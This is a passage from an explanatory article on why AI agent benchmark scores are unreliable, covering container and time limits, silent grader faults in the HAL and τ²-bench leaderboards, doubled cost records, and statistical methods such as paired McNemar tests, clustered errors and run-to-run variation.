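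Most of the gains came from a few tasks on which agents repeatedly ran out of time under the limits but succeeded reliably without them. Five such tasks are worth 5.6 points. The least able models gained the least, probably because they could not solve those tasks however much time they had. The researchers removed both limits together, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

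Faulty containers can matter as much as tight limits. Buchanan and colleagues cite a result from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which repaired the containers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 so that Claude Code would run properly in them. One repair added a software package whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reported that, before it corrected any of the instructions, such repairs raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

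Whether a container works can also depend on where it runs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* notes that three of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, always failed on Amazon's cloud because of assumptions in their set-up. That lowers every agent's score there by 0.4 points. The effect cancels out when one evaluator runs both models on Amazon's cloud, but not when a reader compares a score from there with one from another provider.

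### Time limits and slow servers

Buchanan and colleagues report that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. The two scaffolds ran different models, so the difference does not come from the scaffolds alone.

Besides the agent's own work, the time limit usually covers waiting for the model's provider to respond, repeating failed requests, and downloading software. Running several tasks on one machine divides its network connection among them, which slows the downloads that nearly every Terminal-Bench task needs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* lists server speed and connection sharing among the factors that can move a Terminal-Bench score by 5 to 10 points, but it gives detailed figures only for the memory and time limits.

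Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect. A company can reserve hardware for testing its own model, while outside evaluators usually share servers with everyone else. So when a company tests a competitor's model through a public interface, its own model may have a speed advantage unrelated to ability.

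Submitters can also change the time limits. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a version 1.0 entry for which the company OpenBlock had done this. The maintainers count it as cheating because it alters the benchmark in the agent's favour. OpenBlock said it had not known about the rule and soon submitted new results.

A longer time limit reduces the problem. With eight hours per task on version 4.0, leading models rarely or never ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

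A model that finishes sooner is more useful to many customers, but a score under a short time limit depends on both speed and ability. Readers need the timeout rate to tell how much each contributed.

### Attempts that crash

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat attempts interrupted by machine failures. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 34 and can't finish six because of cluster errors. It scores 60% if the evaluator counts those six as failures and 63.8% if the evaluator excludes them.

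Benchmarks have different rules for attempts that are cut short. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, leaves out attempts interrupted by an outside service failure but scores those that ended because the agent used too much memory. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of a fault in time-series data, restarts attempts that infrastructure failures cut short. Both rules are reasonable, but leaving out crashed attempts can raise a score if crashes are more common on hard tasks.

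When Buchanan and colleagues analyzed why agents failed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, they had to set aside about 27% of the attempts because of infrastructure errors.

Publishing the machine details lets other evaluators reproduce the test conditions when they investigate a difference in scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that every task had eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and got 54.7%, 3 points below the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. The machines are only one possible reason for the difference, because CAIS had also stopped agents from looking up existing fixes.

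### When the grader never runs

Faults in the evaluation code can produce an ordinary-looking score without the log message that a crash or timeout normally leaves. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, looked for such faults in two public leaderboards, HAL and that of τ²-bench. Liu, who also co-wrote the scaffold comparison with Han, recalculated the results from published records without running any agents.

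HAL had tested nine models on the airline part of τ-bench in two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and lower with eight of the nine models. It looked as if a general-purpose agent did much worse on specialised work than one built for it.

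The fault arose in the following steps:

1. The grader runs only at the end of the episode, which is one attempt at a task, as *τ-bench* (2024) explains.
2. An episode ends if the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human colleague. It also ends if the simulated customer answers a message with a special stop marker.
3. The Generalist does all its work in a loop of its own, then sends the customer one closing message and exits.
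4. If the agent transferred the customer along the way, the grader has already run. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually answers the unexpected closing message without the stop marker.
5. The Generalist has already exited, so nothing further happens. The grader never compares the databases, and HAL stores a result of zero, which is the same as for a failed task.

The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes stopped after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit.

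Liu graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's actions in a copy of the environment and applying the benchmark's rule to the final database. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the 13-point gap became a tie.

The fault also distorted comparisons between models in the same scaffold, because it did not affect them all equally:

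| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

GPT-4.1 is two points ahead of o4-mini in the published Generalist results, but 11 points behind when every episode is graded. These figures come from only 41 episodes for GPT-4.1 and 82 for o4-mini, so the size of the new gap is uncertain, but the published lead was no evidence that GPT-4.1 was better.

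Much of the Generalist's improvement came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged. The benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database alone on such a task, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%. In all 23 newly passing episodes on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

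The same lenient rule had already applied to Tool-Calling, so applying it to both scaffolds is fairer than the published comparison. The tie is still weak evidence that the scaffolds are equally good, because 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification, according to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

The replay was also imperfect. Among episodes that the grader had scored, it reproduced the recorded result for 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. Almost all the Generalist disagreements were recorded passes that the replay scored as failures, so the corrected 43% is more likely too low than too high.

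### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

Liu found two other faults in HAL. One inflated the reported cost of some runs. HAL's logging software recorded a model call twice when one piece of software passed it to another, and HAL added up both records. The reported usage was exactly double the true usage in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu could check, and correct in 46. For example, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* results page listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but the logged calls add up to $74.99.

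Because only some of the listed costs were doubled, a model can look twice as expensive as a competitor that cost the same. Liu did not check HAL's GAIA runs, but if the $666 listed for Claude Opus 4 is twice the true cost and the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is correct, Opus cost 2.7 times as much as Sonnet instead of 5.5 times.

The other fault added the grader's actions to the records of what agents did. To find the correct final database, τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds those steps to its list of actions, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but its record contained the complete correct solution.

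These extra actions did not change the published scores, but they can mislead someone who reads the trajectories to find out why one agent did better than another. Removing them from the end of each record is not enough, because in some Generalist records they are in the middle.

### Grading old results again

Terminal-Bench's rule for version numbers sometimes requires re-grading saved trajectories, which should make old and new scores comparable. Liu tested this on τ²-bench by grading saved files with four versions of the evaluation software.

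In one case, the developers had announced the change and it worked as intended. Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of banking tasks, and no result that Liu re-graded went from pass to fail. The correction still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although Gemini's saved work had not changed.

Release 1.0.0 changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its release notes listed the changes but contained no warning that scores might no longer be comparable. Liu applied the new criteria to four older files, and the verdict changed in 77 of 800 episodes. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. A reader comparing a re-graded score with an older one could therefore have found a gain of a few points that came entirely from the change in criteria.

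The largest change came from a bug in the re-grading program. Some telecom runs use a solo mode, in which the agent operates the phone itself instead of guiding a simulated customer. The program detected this mode by checking the agent's name, but it checked for only one of the names in use. For four files in which the agent had a slightly different name, it rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. Each attempt to use a missing tool produced a warning, but the program still printed a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%.

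Most readers would question a fall of that size. A similar bug affecting only one task in thirty would change a score by about three points, and nobody would have a particular reason to look for it.

### How common such faults are, and what happened to these

Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the expectation that others have similar faults is an inference from how developers build them. Each fault came from two pieces of software that worked as designed but were incompatible, such as a grader that waits for a stop marker and a scaffold that exits without producing one. Many other leaderboards combine software in the same way.

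Other benchmarks provide some direct evidence. Buchanan and colleagues manually reviewed 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, which collects tasks from 29 benchmarks in many domains. They found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 of the 34 tasks. For instance, one grader ran the agent's program twice. Because Harbor-Index was still a draft, this does not show how common such bugs are in finished benchmarks.

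The evidence for the three HAL faults is strong because HAL's maintainers reproduced them on their own archive. Liu reported the faults on 3 September 2026, and the maintainers confirmed them on 7 October. By then, the maintainers had already added notes to the leaderboard, in which they warn that some costs are too high, by amounts that vary between rows. They also describe the Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and they tell users to remove the grader's actions from the trajectories.

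The numbers had not changed by 3 November. HAL had not recalculated the costs, and the saved trajectories still contained the grader's actions. Liu had also reported the underlying τ-bench fault and the τ²-bench problems to those projects, but their maintainers had not replied. A volunteer had written a fix for the solo-mode bug, but the τ²-bench maintainers had not yet adopted it. Anyone who copied scores or downloaded trajectories from HAL before October will not have seen the notes.

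### Figures to look for beside a score

Reporting the share of episodes that the grader scored would have exposed the fault in HAL's airline results. An agent with a recorded accuracy of 30% and a graded share of 51% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 30% to 79%, because the other 49% of its episodes were not graded. Even a graded share of 98% leaves accuracy uncertain by up to two points, which can matter when the gain is three points. If a leaderboard publishes trajectories but no graded share, a reader can open some of the failures and check whether they contain a verdict or stop after a message.

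Evaluators should report the rates of infrastructure errors and timeouts separately for each agent, and explain how they count toward the score. If crashes count as failures and one agent crashed in 5% of its attempts while the other never did, the crashes could account for a gap of up to five points. They probably account for less, since Anthropic found that many crashed attempts would have failed anyway. If the weaker agent often timed out, more time might narrow the gap. An evaluator can test this by rerunning both agents with a longer limit.

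Each score should also be reported with the versions of its grader and task data. Two entries in the same leaderboard column may be months apart and come from different grading code, so their dates alone can be a warning. When developers re-grade old results, they can publish the old and new scores side by side, as τ²-bench did for its banking tasks. τ²-bench put results from release 2.0.0 on a separate leaderboard page and warned readers not to compare them with results from earlier releases.

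## Calculating the error from a limited number of tasks

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 165 tasks once, on a test the size of GAIA's validation set. The machines work properly, and the grader scores every attempt. Agent A solves 123 tasks (74.5%) and agent B solves 128 (77.6%), so B leads by five tasks, or 3.0 points.

With a different 165 tasks of the same kind, the counts would have been slightly different, and A might have come out ahead. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation in a score or in a difference between scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for it that assume the tasks are a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks. Other researchers dispute that assumption, and without it the standard error can be several times smaller.

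### From one score to a difference

A task result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent can pass a share *p* of all the tasks in the population, its result on one randomly chosen task has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Agent A's standard error is √(0.745 × 0.255 / 165), or 3.4 points, and agent B's is 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so A's runs from about 68% to 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because the number of tasks is under the square root.

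If the two agents had worked on separate samples of tasks, their errors would be independent and the variances would add up:

SE(difference) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

This gives a standard error of 4.7 points for B's lead, and a 95% interval from about −6 to +12 points. It is the right calculation when the two agents answered different questions.

### When both agents do the same tasks

A and B did the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores and left the difference much as it was. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the agents task by task. It needs the individual results, not only the totals:

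| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 116 | 7 |
| A fails it | 12 | 30 |

The difference between the agents is +1 on the 12 tasks that only B solves, −1 on the 7 that only A solves, and 0 on the other 146. The standard error of the average difference comes from the spread of these 165 values. With *b* tasks solved only by B and *a* only by A, it simplifies to

SE(paired) = √(*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)² / *n*) / *n*

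In this example, the paired standard error is √(19 − 25/165) / 165, or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −2 to +8 points. It is slightly more than half as wide as the unpaired interval, but it still includes zero.

The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a result. If neither agent were better, each of the 19 tasks on which they differ would be equally likely to favour A or B. A fair coin tossed 19 times gives a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 in about 36% of cases, so the p-value is 0.36. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

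A lead of five tasks could not have reached that level. Even if B had solved everything A solved plus five more, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The smallest lead that can be significant in this test is six tasks, or 3.6 points on 165 tasks, and only if A solved no task that B failed.

The lead that B needs grows with the number of tasks on which the agents differ. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an approximate rule that the lead, counted in tasks, should be at least 1.96 times the square root of that number. For 19 tasks this is 8.5. The exact test is stricter. A split of 14 to 5 meets the approximate rule but has a p-value of 0.06, so B would need a split of 15 to 4, which is a lead of 11 tasks, or 6.7 points.

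Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the significance test. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified using only the 209 tasks on which the best 20 disagreed, the spread between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no two neighbouring entries differed significantly. A larger gain on a "hard subset" may therefore be no stronger evidence than the gain on the full benchmark.

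### How much pairing helps

Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two agents' results are more strongly correlated across tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. The correlation between A and B is 0.69. If it were 0.3, the paired standard error would be 3.9 points instead of 2.6.

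*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows the effect of pairing with a coding benchmark where ten models did the same 280 task chains. The paired McNemar test found significant differences in 26 of the 45 pairs of models, while an unpaired test on the same counts found them in 20.

Most announcements publish only totals, so a reader can't count the tasks on which the agents differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of one score. For A and B, this approximation gives 3.4 points, which is too large here but closer than the unpaired estimate of 4.7.

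The table applies these formulas to some of the benchmarks described earlier, for agents that score about 75% with one attempt at each task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Error of one score, and roughly of a paired difference | Error of an unpaired difference | A lead of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 6.1 points | 8.7 points | 12.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 4.6 points | 6.5 points | 6.7 points |
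| GAIA, validation set | 165 | 3.4 points | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
| GAIA, test set | 300 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| OSWorld | 369 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| AutomationBench, private set | 657 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |

Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points on AutomationBench. If Anthropic had scored 657 tasks as pass or fail, the error of that difference would be about 2 points under Wang's approximation, since errors are slightly larger for scores near 50%. The 95% interval would run from about −1 to +6 points, so the lead could be due to the choice of tasks.

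The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence there is for it. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, which is statistically significant because the paired standard error is 0.7 points. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions, but this larger gap is not significant because the paired standard error is 2.1 points.

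### Repeated attempts and related tasks

In all these formulas, *n* is the number of tasks, and each task counts as one independent piece of evidence. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, so a second attempt at the same task adds less information than a new task would. If an evaluator runs an agent five times on 165 tasks and uses all 825 results as *n*, the calculation understates the standard error, giving 1.5 points at a score of 75%.

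The design effect corrects for this. If results come in groups of *m* and any two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is larger than the apparent one by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74. For that correlation, the formula gives a factor of 2.0, and they measured 2.05. With the same correlation, the true standard error for the 825 results would be 3.0 points instead of 1.5, only slightly below the 3.4 points from a single attempt at each task. Each problem required only one response, and agents that take many steps may be less consistent.

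Miller recommends averaging the scores from the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from the spread of the 165 averages. For a paired comparison, the evaluator calculates it from the spread of the differences between the two agents' averages on each task.

The same mistake can occur when several models attempt each task. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests methods for catching agent failures, uses 660 τ-bench runs from four models attempting the same 165 tasks. Treating those runs as independent would make the intervals too narrow, so the paper bases its intervals on the tasks.

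Different tasks can also be related, for instance because they ask about the same document or use the same software. Miller's clustered standard error handles groups of any size. It adds the following to the ordinary variance of the score:

(1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks *i* and *j* from the same group. If an agent tends to pass or fail related tasks together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If the results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. A paired comparison uses the differences between the two agents' scores on each task instead of the scores themselves.

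The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much groups of related tasks affect the random variation in scores on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic uses templates to create many variants of each school mathematics problem, and results on variants from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Drawing 100 problems from ten templates instead of 100 templates raised the random variation in the score from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Grouping had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. Results on tasks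 from the same repository had a correlation of about 0.03, and drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Much of the repository effect came from some repositories having harder tasks than others. A paired comparison removes most of that, since both agents attempt the same tasks. It does not remove the effect of one agent being particularly good at a certain kind of task. If the 165 tasks in the example came in 33 groups of five, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the paired standard error would rise from 2.6 to 3.5 points.

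Whether to treat each domain of a multi-domain benchmark as a group depends on what another edition of the test would contain. If it would always cover the same six business functions in the same proportions, the functions are a fixed part of the design and do not add random error. Qiu tested both cases on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems in several subjects and levels. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and levels varied from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

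Smaller groups within a domain, such as tasks about the same spreadsheet, may still need the correction. The correction also needs a reasonable number of groups. With only two repositories, 95% intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score in 53% of cases.

### Small tests and scores near 0% or 100%

The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows this distribution closely, but the approximation is poor for benchmarks with few tasks and for scores near 0% or 100%.

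If an agent solves 113 of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench (99.1%), the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 97.4% to 100.8%, which includes scores above 100%. If the agent solved all 114, the formula would give a standard error of zero, implying that it was certain to solve every future task. These errors are too small because the formula uses the observed score in place of the true success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 97% will quite often solve 113 or 114 tasks, and the formula then underestimates how much its score varies.

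In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. To check how often the resulting intervals fail, they simulated tests for agents whose true success rates they had set, then counted how many intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. The bootstrap, a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the observed results, was also unreliable on small tests.

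For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements:

- The Wilson interval contains every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed score. It calculates the error separately for each candidate rate, so it never extends beyond 0% or 100%. For 113 of 114 tasks, it runs from 95.2% to 99.8%.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes what is plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If all success rates are equally plausible at first, an agent with *s* passes and *f* fails has a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) distribution for its true rate. The middle 95% of that distribution is the interval.

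The Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe on small tests but usually wider than necessary. The choice of interval makes little difference for mid-range scores on a test of moderate length. For example, Agent A's Wilson interval runs from 67.4% to 80.6%, and each end is within about half a point of the ordinary interval's.

In a paired comparison, the effective sample is the set of tasks on which the agents' results differ, which may be small even on a long test. The exact McNemar test counts the possible splits of these tasks between the agents directly instead of using a normal approximation. To estimate the size of the gap on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of both agents' results and the correlation between them. When tasks were related, they found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included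 the groups of related tasks worked well at every sample size they tried.

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one agent is better, which is what many readers mistakenly think a p-value is. A simple version for A and B considers only the 19 tasks on which they differ and starts by treating every possible share of wins for B as equally plausible. The probability that B is better is then 87%. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.36, because the evidence favours B only weakly. If the two agents cost the same and a buyer has to choose one, B is the better choice.

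The result depends on the prior, so someone who expected a new model to beat its predecessor could justify a higher probability, and a sceptic could justify a lower one. Bowyer and colleagues used priors that favour no particular score. When they simulated agents that did not match those priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones.

### Neighbours on leaderboards

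These methods rarely separate agents with adjacent ranks on real leaderboards. The public records of Terminal-Bench 2.0 include 52,104 attempts by 26 agents. An analysis that resamples whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each task together, fails to separate 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all score between 62% and 67%. Among all 325 pairs, 23% cannot be told apart. Treating every attempt as independent would make the intervals about half as wide, and many more of these gaps would look real.

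Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten agents on three leaderboards into tiers. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level by luck. To correct for this, the researchers randomly swapped the agents' results within each task many times and recorded the largest difference between any two agents each time. They counted a gap as significant only if it was larger than the shuffling usually produced, which kept the chance of any false split at about 5%.

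On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The test can detect larger gaps, since it would detect a difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time and it placed ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. In September 2024, when the top ten spanned 19.2 points, the same method divided them into three tiers. The leading agents' scores have since become too close for 500 tasks to rank them.

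The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. OSWorld-Verified had two tiers, with two agents ahead of the rest, although only seven of its top ten had published results for each task. OSWorld-Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests general computer use, so the finding extends beyond coding, but the sample of agents is small.

The number of tiers is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents split into two tiers in 59% of the samples. The single tier therefore does not establish that all ten agents belong in the same tier.

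Liu and colleagues got a similar result with the exact McNemar test, which found no significant difference between any of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Typical neighbours differed by only one in the number of tasks solved, but disagreed on 61 tasks. On a larger set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, where agents' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test found a significant difference in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The test can therefore detect differences between agents, but the top agents on SWE-bench Verified are too close for it to do so with that few tasks.

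### Failing to separate two agents does not show them equal

The interval for B's lead over A runs from −2 to +8 points, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with an 8-point lead, which would matter to any buyer. A p-value of 0.36 means only that the data do not rule out a tie. The best estimate of the lead is still 3 points.

Showing that two agents are practically equal requires a different test. The evaluator chooses the largest difference that would not matter, for example 2 points, and then checks whether the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. On 165 tasks with this much disagreement, no result could pass this test, because the interval would run from about −5 to +5 even if A and B had the same score.

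A test may fail to separate the first agent from the second and the second from the third, yet clearly separate the first from the third. No two adjacent agents in the SWE-bench Verified top 30 were separable, but Liu and colleagues found that 194 of all 435 pairs were separable before correcting for the number of tests, and 41 after. Sorting agents into tiers can therefore put agents that differ in the same tier and almost identical agents in different tiers.

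### A sample of tasks or a fixed set

An agent that always solves the same half of a 100-task benchmark and always fails the other half scores exactly 50% on every run. Miller's formula still gives that score a standard error of 5 points. Whether the error is 5 points or zero depends on what the score is meant to measure.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is an agent's expected score on the tasks in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score across the wider population of similar tasks. Variation between attempts adds error to estimates of both, while the choice of tasks adds error only to estimates of generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work,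 notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For a score averaged over *R* attempts at each of *N* tasks, Zhou and colleagues write the two variances as

fixed set: *w* / (*N* × *R*)

wider population: (*v* + *w* / *R*) / *N*

where *w* is the average variance between attempts at the same task and *v* is the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success. More attempts reduce only the part that contains *w*. In their data, *w* was typically about a third of *v*. If the same ratio held for 165 tasks, five attempts at each and a score of 75%, the standard error would be 0.8 points for the fixed set and 3.0 for the wider population. The 1.5 points from counting all 825 results as independent would be about twice too large for one purpose and half of what the other requires.

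*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) argues that the fixed set is the right target when someone reports performance on a published benchmark or compares two models on the same problems. Repeating the evaluation would reuse those problems, so differences in their difficulty are not random error. Ye accepts the wider target when the problems stand in for a population of tasks, as they do in most questions about how a training method affects a model's ability.

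Wang argues that the error on most benchmarks should include the variation from the choice of questions, because readers care about the ability behind a score and not about the particular questions. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving test with public questions that learners are supposed to memorise, or a set of important unsolved problems. Wang does not count Terminal-Bench as an exception, and calls its published confidence intervals incorrect because they include only the variation between runs.

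The scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are listed with margins of error of about two points. Margins that included the choice of tasks would be six or seven points, given 89 tasks, five attempts at each, and the correlations between attempts found on version 2.0.

The wider error treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a larger population, but no benchmark is chosen that way. GAIA's annotators wrote questions that met the designers' criteria. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website, so they call the wider population an idealisation and report both errors. The smaller error is still no safer for a buyer to rely on. A company's own invoices or support tickets may differ from the benchmark's tasks in ways that no sampling formula includes, so the wider error is better read as a minimum.

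Pairing can make the two answers more similar. When two models find the same tasks hard, the choice of tasks contributes little to the difference between them, and most of the remaining error comes from variation between attempts. Wang found this for most pairs of models. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two models still in training, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much error as the variation between attempts. In such a case, a lead that holds up over many attempts on the same tasks would probably hold up on similar new tasks. With one attempt per task, it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the error comes from each source.

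B solved five more of these 165 tasks than A in this run, and that count needs no error interval. Whether B would lead again on the same tasks depends on how consistent the agents are, which cannot be measured from one attempt at each task. With a paired error of 2.6 points, the lead is too small to establish that B is better at this kind of work.

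## Measuring variation between runs and the effect of picking the best

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets different scores. Its language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run should be the same.

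In practice, runs at temperature 0 differ too. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. Each token depends on everything before it, so one changed token alters the probabilities of all that follow. Web services that respond slowly or return different results also add variation.

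*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. The agent had to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that a program could loop over its pages. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, then put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

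The changed word was the first difference between the runs, but it may not have decided the outcome, because the runs kept diverging afterwards. Setting the temperature to 0 only delays the divergence. With DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, pairs of runs typically diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs, the typical distance of one run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5.

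| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 60.6% | 66.6% |

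Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points, so it can change what the test measures without making the results more repeatable.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. The standard deviation is smaller for agents that score near the top of the scale. If tasks succeed or fail independently, it is at most about 1 point for an agent that scores 95% on 500 tasks.

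The ten runs also show how consistent the agents were on individual tasks. If an agent solves task *i* in *c*ᵢ of *m* runs, averaging over every possible choice of *k* runs gives

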